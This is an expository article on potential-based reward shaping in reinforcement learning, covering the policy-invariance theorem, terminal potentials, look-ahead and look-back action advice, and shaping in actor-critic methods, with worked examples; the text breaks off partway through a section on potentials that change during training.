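# Potential-based reward shaping when the potential changes over time, depends on actions, or comes from an exploration bonus

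## How a fixed potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In many tasks, reward is rare. A robot arm may receive none until it has reached for an object, gripped it and set it down in the right place, and an agent that starts by moving at random may take a very long time to do all of this even once. Reward shaping adds reward for intermediate steps during training so that the agent can start learning sooner. However, the agent may learn to collect this extra reward and neglect the task.

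Potential-based reward shaping is designed to add a bonus to the agent's reward without changing which policies are optimal. The designer assigns a number, the potential, to every state, and the bonus for each step is the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. If the potential is a fixed function of the state, and its value at the end of an episode is chosen carefully, the policies that were optimal without the bonus remain optimal with it. Researchers have since proposed potentials that depend on actions, change during training or come from exploration bonuses, and the proof for the fixed case shows why each of these needs its own conditions.

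### States, actions and Q-values

The standard model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another (the dynamics), a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Discounting reduces later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 two steps ahead counts as 0.81. The return is the sum of all discounted rewards from a given moment on.

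A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy achieves the highest expected return from every state. The Q-value Q(s, a) of a policy is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Q*(s, a) is the Q-value of an optimal policy, and V*(s) is the largest Q*(s, a) over all actions a. An agent that knows Q* can act optimally without further planning by choosing the action with the largest Q*-value in each state.

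Q-learning is a classic algorithm for estimating Q* without knowing the dynamics. It keeps a table with one entry for each state and action. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s', the algorithm changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a' available in s', and the learning rate α sets how far each update moves the old estimate towards the new one. If the learning rate shrinks suitably and the agent keeps trying every action, the table converges to Q* from any initial values.

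### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't penalize it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost none on the rest, so circling was a sound response to these rewards.

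Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a row of four states that leads to a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for each move toward the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back earns −1. The agent can then gain 1 from each pair of moves by going back and forth indefinitely, which eventually earns more than the 100 for reaching the goal. Klassen instead gives the four states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adds the change in potential to the reward for each move. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now earns −4, so the pair totals −2, the same as without the bonus.

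### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general result. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and add to the task reward the shaping reward

F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The shaped problem then has the same set of optimal policies as the original, a property known as policy invariance. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025), Porteus established a similar result in 1975 and called it the transformation method.

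The proof needs only a sum. Take any sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ and add up the shaping rewards along it, each with its discount:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

In the discounted sum of shaping rewards, each potential between the first and the last appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent enters a state and a minus sign when it leaves. Both carry the same discount, so they cancel. This telescoping leaves only −Φ(s₀) and γⁿΦ(sₙ). If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the second term shrinks to zero as n grows, and the sum approaches −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does.

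Now fix a state s and an action a. Every trajectory that begins there picks up the same −Φ(s) from shaping, so the expected return shifts by that amount too:

shaped Q*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

The subtracted amount depends on the state but not on the action, so the actions in each state keep their ranking and the differences between their values. According to the notes in *Reward Shaping*, this also preserves approximate solutions, because a policy that falls short of the optimum by some margin in the original problem falls short by the same margin in the shaped one. Klassen presents the same result through the Bellman equation, the recursive equation that Q* satisfies. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and regrouping the terms gives the Bellman equation of the shaped problem.

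Individual steps can still earn a positive bonus when the bonuses telescope. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in the survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can earn one on single transitions around a loop, but no policy can raise its total by looping, because every policy ends up with the same boundary terms. The bicycle's bonuses did allow a policy to raise its total by looping.

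The formula for the shaped Q-value also suggests using V* as the potential. With Φ = V*, the optimal value in the shaped problem is zero in every state, so an optimal action can be identified from its immediate expected shaped reward, which is zero. V* is usually unknown before learning, but an estimate may be enough. In one of the grid worlds of Ng, Harada and Russell, each step gives a reward of −1, and an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. Their potential was minus the number of grid steps to the goal, divided by 0.8, which is a rough estimate of V*. They reported that potentials of this kind substantially reduced learning time.

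Conversely, Ng, Harada and Russell showed that if the designer does not know the dynamics, any additive bonus not derived from a potential may produce suboptimal policies unless one makes further assumptions about the problem. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner and colleagues (2022) proved that the potential form is still the only one guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy in some cases where the designer knows which states can follow which, but not with what probability.

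### Wait or finish

A small problem is enough to check these formulas by hand. It has one state, S, in which the agent can act, and two actions. "Finish" gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. "Wait" gives a reward of 0 and returns the agent to S. The discount factor is 0.9.

The best plan is to finish immediately, which gives Q*(S, finish) = 1. Waiting once and then finishing gives Q*(S, wait) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. An agent that waits forever earns 0.

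If S has potential 5 and the potential after the end is 0, finishing now brings a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5, for a total of −4. Waiting brings an immediate reward of 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, which is much higher than −4, but it leaves the agent in S, where the best it can do is finish for −4. The shaped Q-value of waiting is therefore −0.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = −4.1. Both Q-values are exactly 5 below the originals, so finishing is still better by 0.1. An agent that waits forever receives −0.5 at each step, for a discounted total of −0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = −5, which is also 5 below the original value of 0.

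### What is left over when an episode stops

The result depends on the calculation's assumption that the potential is zero after the episode ends. In an endless task, discounting removes the end term, γⁿΦ(sₙ). In an episodic task, where each run stops after finitely many steps, this term remains unless the potential there is set to zero, and both the final state sₙ and the length n can depend on the agent's actions.

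Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that a nonzero potential at a goal state can change the optimal policy. In his example, the agent is in a state with potential 0 and chooses between two goals, each of which ends the episode. The first goal has reward 0 and potential 1000, and the second has reward 100 and potential 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the goal with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Ng, Harada and Russell had left shaping rewards undefined for actions taken in goal states, which was reasonable because the agent doesn't act there. But the goal's potential also enters the reward one step earlier, when the agent arrives, and their treatment did not deal with that. In his 2010 thesis, Grześ had proposed giving no shaping reward on the last transition. He rejected this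 remedy in the 2017 paper because the potentials of the states just before the goals could have the same imbalance.

His solution is to set Φ(sₙ) = 0 for whatever state the trajectory stops in. The last transition then cancels any potential the agent has gained or lost along the way. When a time limit ends a trajectory, its last state also counts as terminal, but the same state keeps its ordinary potential in trajectories that pass through it.

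Setting the potential to zero at a goal is convenient but not always necessary. In Bahrpeyma's formulation, the leftover term only has to be independent of the agent's actions. Grześ wrote an undiscounted task as a linear program and found that the part of the shaping reward a policy can affect is each goal's potential, weighted by the probability of ending there. If all goals have the same potential, that part is constant, which is why the goal in Klassen's row of states can have a potential of 9 without changing the optimal policy. With discounting, giving all goals the same potential is not enough, because the agent can still choose when to receive it.

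A badly chosen terminal potential can change the optimal policy even in the wait-or-finish problem, which has only one way to end. If the potential after the end is −2, finishing now gives a shaped return of 1 + 0.9 × (−2) − Φ(S) = −0.8 − Φ(S). Waiting forever never reaches the terminal potential, so its shaped return is still −Φ(S), which is higher.

| Plan | No shaping | Terminal potential 0 | Terminal potential −2 |
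|---|---|---|---|
| Finish now | 1 | 1 − Φ(S) | −0.8 − Φ(S) |
| Wait once, then finish | 0.9 | 0.9 − Φ(S) | −0.72 − Φ(S) |
| Wait for ever | 0 | −Φ(S) | −Φ(S) |

In the last column, every delay makes the penalty smaller, so the best plan is never to finish. The choice of Φ(S) doesn't affect this, because Φ(S) appears in every row.

It is easy to make this kind of mistake without mentioning potentials. A designer who adds a constant c to every reward is in effect using the constant potential c/(γ − 1) in every state, including terminal states. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Sun and colleagues missed the terminal condition when they analysed constant shifts as a way to steer exploration, so their shift can alter the optimal policy of an episodic task. For example, adding 1 to every reward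 in the wait-or-finish problem makes finishing worth 2 and waiting for ever worth 10.

Grześ also examined the end term in two related settings. In games with several learning agents, the counterpart of an optimal policy is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. He took a two-move coordination game for two agents and assigned a large potential to the final state that gives a reward of −10. This created a new equilibrium in which both agents head for that state. He then considered R-max, an algorithm that learns a model of the task and plans as if insufficiently explored states led to the highest possible value. Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov had concluded in 2008 that R-max stays optimistic under shaping only if the potential never falls below the true optimal value. Grześ traced this condition to a term added by mistake in their formula for the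 shaped return. Because the planner treats unexplored states as terminal, R-max stays optimistic if those states have non-negative potentials and the real terminal states the agent already knows have zero potential.

Keeping the end term can be useful when a task gives reward only at the goal. Setting the terminal potential to zero then gives every failed episode the same shaped return, however close the agent came to the goal. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore keeps non-zero terminal potentials, openly giving up the guarantee of an unchanged optimal policy to speed up learning. The end term may also be small enough to tolerate when episodes stop at a time limit. In the navigation task of *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), episodes stop after 324 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, so at most about 4 per cent of the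 largest potential remains.

### Shaping as a choice of initial Q-values

For Q-learning the effect of a fixed potential has a second description. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two learners. One starts from some table of Q-values and receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but its table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. Suppose both see the same transition from s to s' with task reward r. The first learner corrects its entry in proportion to

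r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a),

and the second in proportion to

r + γ max [Q(s', a') + Φ(s')] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

Since Φ(s') is the same for every action a', it can be moved outside the maximum, and the two expressions are equal. By induction, the tables differ by Φ(s) throughout training.

For the learners also to behave alike, they must choose actions by a rule that depends only on the differences between Q-values within a state. Wiewiora calls such rules advantage-based. They include greedy choice, which always takes the action with the highest Q-value; ε-greedy choice, which does the same except for a small fraction ε of random actions; and Boltzmann softmax, which picks actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their scaled Q-values. The two learners would behave differently under a rule that depends on the absolute size of Q-values, such as one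 that explores until some value passes a threshold.

Wiewiora advised anyone with a table of discrete states to initialise it with the potential and leave the rewards unchanged. His result extends to Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, and to other methods that update estimates from later estimates. Bahrpeyma warns against applying it without qualification to neural networks and other nonlinear approximations, where correcting the value of one state also changes the values of others.

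The equivalence explains how shaping can speed up or slow down learning without changing the optimal policy. Initial Q-values strongly affect how long an agent takes to reach a goal for the first time. Wiewiora cites earlier results that this time can be exponential in the number of states and actions with pessimistic values, but is polynomial with optimistic values in a deterministic environment. Shaping can slow learning even in the wait-or-finish problem. Without shaping, a greedy Q-learner with a learning rate of 1 and all Q-values initialized to zero tries finishing, receives a reward of 1, and finishes in every later episode. With Φ(S) = 5 and a terminal potential of zero, its estimate for finishing drops to −4 after one try, and it then waits sixteen times before its estimate for waiting falls below −4. After that it finishes every time, as the theorem requires.

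Müller and Kudenko found a much larger effect in a 25 by 25 grid, using the ideal potential Φ = V*. With initial Q-values of zero, the agent learned quickly, though its performance took longer to settle. With initial values of 1 or −1, it had not converged after 100,000 training steps. They propose shifting the potential of all non-terminal states by a constant, which adjusts the shaping rewards between those states to suit the initial values. The drawback is that the terminal potential must stay at zero, so the shaping reward on the last transition changes by the full constant.

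That last transition can mislead a learner even when the theorem holds exactly. The navigation task in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* contains lava that ends the episode, and one of its potentials is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to run from −1 to 0. Halfway to the goal, the best possible step forward earns a shaping reward of 0.12. A step into the lava earns 0.5, because the potential jumps from −0.5 to the zero required at the end of an episode. The discounted shaping rewards over a full episode add up to 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so only the task reward separates the two outcomes, and an agent early in training has not yet found it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that the theorem fixes where learning should end up but gives no rate of convergence, and that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily.

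### Two questions for every other potential

A shaping method that doesn't use a fixed potential over states has to account for both terms left by the telescoping sum, one from the start and one from the end. With Φ(s), the start term can't depend on the action being chosen, because the agent is already in s when it decides. If the potential also varies with the action, each action may have a different start term, which can change how the actions rank. The agent can influence the end term if the potential differs between endings, or if discounting that term rewards the agent for stopping earlier or later.

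Satisfactory answers to both questions show that the shaped problem has the right optimal policies. Determining whether and how soon a given algorithm finds one of them within the available training time still requires convergence proofs or experiments.

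## Advice about actions: look-ahead and look-back potentials

A potential over states can express that one state is better than another, but designers often know something about which actions to take. In mountain car, a standard test problem, an underpowered car in a valley has to swing back and forth until it is fast enough to climb the hill to the goal. A useful hint is to push in whichever direction the car is already moving. A state potential can express this only indirectly, for example by giving higher values to states with more energy, and the agent must then learn which pushes lead to those states.

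Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore let the potential Φ(s, a) depend on the action as well as the state. They proposed two ways of turning it into a shaping reward. Look-ahead advice adds the potential of the next action and subtracts that of the current one. Look-back advice adds the potential of the current action and subtracts that of the previous one. They presented both as ways to give an agent arbitrary advice without changing the optimal policy, but each needs conditions that a fixed state potential does not.

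### Look-ahead advice

The shaping reward for look-ahead advice is

F(s, a, s', a') = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a),

where a' is the action the agent takes after arriving in s'. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the reward for a step depends on the state, the action and the next state. Here it also depends on what the agent does next, so two agents that make the same transition can receive different rewards because they follow different policies. The shaped problem is no longer an ordinary Markov decision process over the original states, and the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell does not cover it.

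Any particular policy still has well-defined Q-values, and the shaping rewards still telescope:

[γΦ(s₁, a₁) − Φ(s₀, a₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂, a₂) − Φ(s₁, a₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ, aₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ, aₙ) − Φ(s₀, a₀)

Once the designer has dealt with the end term in the same way as for a state potential, this leaves, for every policy π,

shaped Q^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s, a).

The start term now varies with the action. It is largest for the actions the designer recommends, so an agent that simply picks the highest shaped Q-value is biased against the advice. The remedy is to add the potential back when choosing:

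π(s) = argmax over a of [Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a)]

With exact values, the sum in brackets is the original Q-value. A policy that always makes this biased greedy choice using its own shaped Q-values is therefore greedy with respect to its own original Q-values, which is the condition for optimality in the original problem. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) states the same requirement.

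The wait-or-finish problem shows what goes wrong without it. Let Φ(S, finish) = 0.5 and Φ(S, wait) = 0, which is correct advice. Finishing now has a shaped value of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The shaped value of waiting depends on what the agent does next. If it finishes next time, waiting earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 now, plus a discounted 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 from finishing, for a total of 0.9. If it keeps waiting for ever, the total is 0.

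| What the agent will do next time | Shaped value of finishing | Shaped value of waiting | Plain greedy choice | Biased greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 0.5 | 0.9 | Wait | Finish (1 against 0.9) |
| Wait for ever | 0.5 | 0 | Finish | Finish (1 against 0) |

No plain greedy policy is consistent with itself. If the agent expects to finish next time, it prefers to wait now, but next time it faces the same choice and waits again. If it expects to wait forever, it prefers to finish now.

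A policy that chooses at random can be consistent and still perform poorly. Suppose the agent finishes with probability 1/9 at each step. Its expected return V in the original problem satisfies V = 1/9 + 8/9 × 0.9 × V, so V = 5/9, or about 0.56, whereas finishing at once earns 1. Waiting then has a shaped value of 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5, the same as finishing, so the agent has no reason to change its policy.

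### Look-ahead advice as a choice of initial Q-values

Wiewiora's equivalence between a fixed state potential and initial Q-values has a counterpart here, which Wiewiora and colleagues proved for look-ahead advice. One learner starts from a table Q, receives look-ahead advice and makes biased choices. Another receives no advice and makes ordinary choices, but Φ(s, a) is added to each entry of its table at the start. After a transition from s to s' with task reward r, the first learner corrects its entry in proportion to

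r + γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) + γQ(s', a') − Q(s, a),

which can be regrouped as

r + γ[Q(s', a') + Φ(s', a')] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a)].

The brackets contain the entries of the second learner's table, so the regrouped expression is that learner's correction. If both learners are trained on the same experience, their tables differ by Φ(s, a) throughout training. This holds only if the potential and the Q-value use the same next action a'. In Q-learning that is the action with the highest sum of Q-value and potential, and in Sarsa it is the action the agent takes next.

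The two learners also choose actions in the same way, because the advised learner ranks actions by Q + Φ and the other has those sums in its table. This holds for any action-selection rule, provided the advised learner applies it to the sums, whereas with a state potential the rule had to depend only on differences between Q-values.

The result implies that tabular Q-learning can still find the optimal policy with look-ahead advice and biased action choices, because under its usual conditions it converges from any initial values. As with a state potential, a designer using a table could instead enter the advice as initial Q-values and leave the rewards unchanged. The advice is then a first guess that the agent's experience gradually overwrites.

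### Look-back advice

Look-back advice moves the start term to an action the agent has already taken. At step t, the shaping reward is

F = Φ(sₜ, aₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)/γ,

with the previous potential set to zero on the first step of an episode. The division by γ is needed because each potential is subtracted one step later than it is added, and the later step is discounted once more. From step t onwards, the discounted shaping rewards are

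[Φ(sₜ, aₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)/γ] + γ[Φ(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ, aₜ)/γ] + …

The potential Φ(sₜ, aₜ) cancels, as does every later potential except the last. The start term is −Φ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)/γ. The previous action is already fixed when the agent chooses aₜ, so this term is the same for every option. The ranking of the expected returns is therefore unchanged, and the agent can choose greedily as usual.

The theorem for fixed state potentials gives the same answer if the previous state and action count as part of the current state. When this enlarged state has the potential Ψ = Φ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)/γ, the standard shaping reward, γ times the next Ψ minus the current Ψ, is exactly the look-back reward. Look-back advice is therefore ordinary potential-based shaping on the enlarged state.

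Most agents do not keep that memory in their Q-tables, which have one entry for each current state and action, so each entry averages over whatever the agent did before. If the policy is fixed and depends only on the current state, the average deduction is the same for every action in that state. But during learning the policy changes, and the agent may try different actions after different histories. Wiewiora and colleagues restricted look-back advice to on-policy learning, in which the agent evaluates the policy it is following, as Sarsa does. In off-policy learning, the recorded deductions can come from previous actions that the evaluated policy would not have taken. Wiewiora and colleagues also had no proof that learning with look-back advice converges.

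A calculation in the wait-or-finish problem suggests that this gap is real. Let Φ(S, wait) = 0.2, which is mildly bad advice, and Φ(S, finish) = 0. Consider a Sarsa agent that nearly always finishes at once, so its entry for finishing is close to 1. Occasionally it explores by waiting, collects the bonus of 0.2 and returns to S. Sarsa then estimates the value of waiting as 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, which is higher than the value of finishing. This estimate is too high because finishing after a wait carries a deduction of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and so brings only 0.78. The correct value of waiting is 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.78 = 0.9. The error arises because the table has a single entry for finishing, learned almost entirely from episodes with no previous wait.

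A greedy agent would therefore switch to waiting. Once it mostly waits, its table reflects the deduction and its earlier preference returns. An agent that learned from complete returns, or whose table included the previous action, would not have this problem. The telescoping argument applies to true returns, but a learner that updates each estimate from the next one can miss the cancellation if its estimates omit the previous action.

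### The last action's potential

Look-back advice also leaves an end term. In an episode with n actions, numbered from 0, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁).

The shaping reward adds the potential of the last action, but no later step subtracts it. Setting the potential of a terminal state to zero doesn't fix this by itself, because the leftover potential belongs to an action the agent took before the episode ended.

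This changes the optimal policy of the wait-or-finish problem if Φ(S, finish) = −2 and Φ(S, wait) = 0. Finishing at once then gives 1 − 2 = −1, waiting once and then finishing gives 0.9 × (1 − 2) = −0.9, and waiting forever gives 0, so the best plan is never to finish. Subtracting the last action's potential when the episode terminates fixes this. Here, that adds 2 to the final reward, so finishing at once is worth 1 again and waiting once before finishing is worth 0.9.

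| Plan | Look-back advice, not settled | Look-back advice, settled at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Finish now | −1 | 1 |
| Wait once, then finish | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wait for ever | 0 | 0 |

In practice, the repair to look-back advice is to withhold the bonus for the last action while still subtracting the potential of the action before it. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of schemes that subtract each bonus after a fixed delay or at the end of the episode, whichever comes first. With a delay of one step, the formula is look-back advice with this repair.

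Later summaries have sometimes applied the condition for look-ahead advice to both methods. Bahrpeyma writes that look-ahead and look-back advice must modify action selection rather than the reward to remain sound. Forbes and colleagues write that state-action potentials must be removed from the final Q-values. Both statements fit look-ahead advice, because its start term depends on the action being chosen. But look-back advice works through the reward alone, and its conditions concern the end of the episode and what the value estimates record.

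### Which advice suits which method

Wiewiora and colleagues compared look-ahead and look-back advice in a 10 by 10 gridworld. Look-ahead advice did better when the potential described how good the states were, and look-back advice did better when the potential described which actions to prefer. In the second case, the look-ahead agent began by following the optimal policy and then abandoned it for a while.

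The equivalence with initial Q-values explains this odd behaviour. Preferences among actions can rank the actions correctly at the start, but they don't set the overall level of the values. Suppose an agent is ten steps from a goal in a long row of states, each step gives a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. The potential is 0 for a step forward and −1.5 for a step back, all Q-values start at zero, and the learning rate is 1. The agent's sums of Q-value and potential then start at 0 for forward and −1.5 for back, so it walks straight to the goal. The first run lowers every forward sum to −1, and the second lowers them to −2, except next to the goal, where −1 is correct. On the third run, the sum is −2 for forward and −1.5 for back, so the agent steps back.

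The true values are −10 and −12, so the advised order was correct. But the agent tries only the advised action, and each time finds it worse than its initial value. The alternatives keep their optimistic values until the agent has tried them too. Müller and Kudenko studied the same kind of mismatch between the level of a potential and the initial Q-values, but for state potentials. A potential that estimates Q* has both the right ranking and the right level, so it is the natural choice for look-ahead advice.

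Look-back advice doesn't depend on the starting level in this way, because the difference in potential between actions appears in the reward each time the agent acts. If the recommended action has potential 1 and the others 0, choosing it always earns 1 more on that step than choosing another. Look-back advice is less suited to a potential that depends only on the state, because all actions in a state then receive the same bonus, and the reward for reaching a better state arrives one step late. With such a potential, look-ahead advice is ordinary potential-based shaping, which rewards the improvement on the step that produced it.

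### Policies that choose at random

The biased greedy choice assumes that the agent picks the action with the highest value. Some problems need a policy that chooses at random, for instance because the agent can't tell apart two states that require different actions. In others, the actions form a continuous range, such as the force on a car, so comparing all of them is impractical. Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning*, set out to extend advice to these cases.

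The extension to random policies is straightforward for potentials over states. Shaping lowers the expected return of every policy, random or not, by the same amount, so the best random policy is still the best.

Xiao and colleagues proved a related result for soft Q-learning, a variant in which the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. Soft Q-learning replaces the maximum over the next Q-values with the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. Adding φ(s') to every Q-value in a state raises this logarithm by φ(s'), as it does the maximum, so shaping with a state potential is again equivalent to changing the initial Q-values. The proof assumes that the Q-values are stored in a table, and they note that the result may fail with a function approximator such as a neural network. Neither this proof nor the one for random policies covers potentials over actions.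 In soft Q-learning, a potential φ(s', a') differs between the terms of the sum, so it can't be moved outside the logarithm.

With look-ahead advice, a stochastic policy that is optimal in the shaped problem is generally not optimal in the original one. Choosing the action with the highest sum of Q-value and potential easily recovers an optimal deterministic policy, but it cannot produce a stochastic one. Xiao and colleagues therefore corrected the training of the policy.

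### Correcting the policy gradient

Policy gradient methods adjust the parameters of a policy directly, making actions more likely in proportion to the return that followed them. REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, waits until the end of an episode and uses the actual return. Look-ahead advice changes the return after action aₜ by

γᵀ⁻ᵗφ(s_T, a_T) − φ(sₜ, aₜ),

where T is the final step. This biases the gradient, and recommended actions receive too little credit. Undoing the change would remove the bias, but it would also restore the original return exactly, so the advice would have no effect at all.

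Xiao and colleagues turned to actor-critic methods, which learn before the episode is over. These methods train a policy, the actor, alongside an estimate V(s) of the expected return from each state, the critic. After each step they compute an error

δ = r + F + γV(s') − V(s),

which is positive when the step went better than the critic expected. With look-ahead advice, the critic learns from δ, while the actor learns from δ + φ(s, a). Writing out F gives the actor's signal as

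r + γφ(s', a') + γV(s') − V(s).

Because the potential of the current action has cancelled, advice about what to do in s doesn't directly make the recommended action more likely there. It rewards the agent for reaching a state where it then follows the advice, but only until the critic has learned the shaped values. V(s') is then lower than the original value by the average potential of the actions the policy takes in s', which offsets γφ(s', a') on average. The biased greedy choice, by contrast, makes an agent follow the advice from its first step.

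For look-back advice, Xiao and colleagues left the actor's update unchanged. They proved that adding back the expected potential of the previous action would make no difference on average, because this potential does not depend on the current action. Any such term has zero average effect on the policy gradient because the action probabilities sum to 1.

This proof covers only the potential that look-back advice subtracts. The critic's estimate for the next state must cancel the potential that the advice adds, φ(sₜ, aₜ), but a critic that takes only the state as input can deduct only the average potential of the actions that lead to that state. In the earlier example with Φ(S, wait) = 0.2, V(S) is close to 1 if the actor nearly always finishes. Waiting then produces an error of 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 − 1 = 0.1 instead of the correct −0.1, and finishing produces 0, so the actor learns to wait more often.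 The unmodified update is unbiased only if the critic can account for the previous action, for example because the next state reveals it.

The convergence theorem of Xiao and colleagues assumes that the critic is a linear function of known features, that it learns much faster than the actor, and that the gradient of the log-probabilities is bounded. Under these conditions, at any point where the algorithm settles,

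size of the original problem's policy gradient ≤ C × the critic's approximation error,

where C is a constant. If the critic is exact, the gradient is zero, so no small change to the policy's parameters improves the original return to first order. This is weaker than policy invariance, since the gradient can also be zero at a policy that is far from the best. They wrote out the proof for look-ahead advice and stated that the look-back case is similar, but that case would also have to deal with the missing previous action.

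### Experiments with actor-critic agents

Xiao and colleagues tested both forms in a 10 by 10 grid where the agent had to jump over a puddle across one row. The reward was -0.05 for each action and 1000 for reaching the goal. The two squares next to the goal looked identical to the agent but required different moves, so the best policy had to choose at random there. The action potential was large for moves that brought the agent closer to the goal. They compared this with a state potential that was higher beyond the puddle and was matched to the average of the action potential over all actions in each state.

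When a jump succeeded with probability 0.2, the agent with look-back advice learned to reach the goal in about 25 episodes, compared with 125 without advice. The state potential helped only slightly. With look-ahead advice, rewards rose quickly in the first few episodes, but progress then slowed, and the agent needed about as many episodes as it did without advice. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a good action can look bad under look-ahead advice if the agent's next action is poor. Look-back advice avoids this because it uses only actions the agent has already chosen.

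The other test was a version of mountain car with a continuous range of forces. The agent received a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a penalty equal to the force squared for each push, so it could get stuck in a policy of standing still at the bottom. The action potential was 1 for pushing in the direction of motion and 0 otherwise. The state potential was the car's position plus a constant, so it increased towards the goal. Each method had ten runs with different random seeds.

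| Method | Runs in which the agent learned to reach the goal |
|---|---|
| No advice | 1 of 10 |
| State potential | 2 of 10 |
| Look-ahead advice | 4 of 10 |
| Look-back advice | 10 of 10 |

The state potential gave a weak result partly because it was based on position, which discourages the car from backing away from the goal to gather the speed it needs. The comparison between look-ahead and look-back advice is more direct because both used the same potential. The algorithm doesn't cancel the last action's potential, but in mountain car the leftover amount is at most 1, which is small compared with the reward of 100.

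Both tests used good advice, so an agent that treated the advice as a permanent bonus might also have done well. The results therefore don't show whether an agent with look-back advice would recover from bad advice.

*Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2022) extends the approach to several agents learning together. Each agent's potential can depend on what all the agents observe and do, and its critic uses the same information during training. After training, each agent acts on its own observations. As with a single agent, the actor's update includes the current potential as a correction under look-ahead advice and needs no correction under look-back advice. In three simulated tasks with rare rewards, agents with advice learned faster and received more reward than agents without it.

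In *Reward Shaping Using Convolutional Neural Network*, Sami, Otrok and colleagues (2022) trained a network to produce a potential for each action and used it as look-ahead advice. Their policy learns from a weighted combination of the original and shaped Q-values, αQ + (1 − α)Q_φ, where α here is a mixing weight. If the values are exact, Q_φ is Q − φ(s, a), and the combination equals Q − (1 − α)φ(s, a). Neither this formula nor their pseudo-code corrects for this by adding the potential back, so an accurate critic would undervalue the actions to which the network assigns high potentials. They tested the method on twenty Atari games and four simulated control tasks and reported the best average results among the methods they compared. These results are evidence that the method helped in practice, but they do not show that it preserves the optimal policy.

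## Potentials that change while the agent learns

The potentials in the previous sections did not change. Many systems instead build their potential during training, from the agent's experience, a planner or a model that trains alongside the agent. The same step can then earn different shaping rewards early and late in training. Researchers long assumed that an agent could not settle on a policy until the potential stopped changing.

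Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that if the shaping rewards keep changing, they may never reinforce any one strategy consistently, and the agent has no definite shaped problem to solve. Laud was less concerned about shaping rewards that come from a potential. Since every fixed potential preserves the optimal policy, an agent could safely rely on the potential at any stage of training. The learning algorithm would converge to an optimal policy as long as the potential converged, but a potential that diverged would prevent this.

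Laud's own method shows how either can happen. It raises the potential of a state when the agent gets there by a move that the designer counts as progress. In a gridworld with the start in the bottom left corner and the goal in the top right, the designer's advice was that moving up or right is good. After each such move from s to s', the method made the update

Φ(s') ← Φ(s') + 0.5 [Φ(s) + 35 − γΦ(s')],

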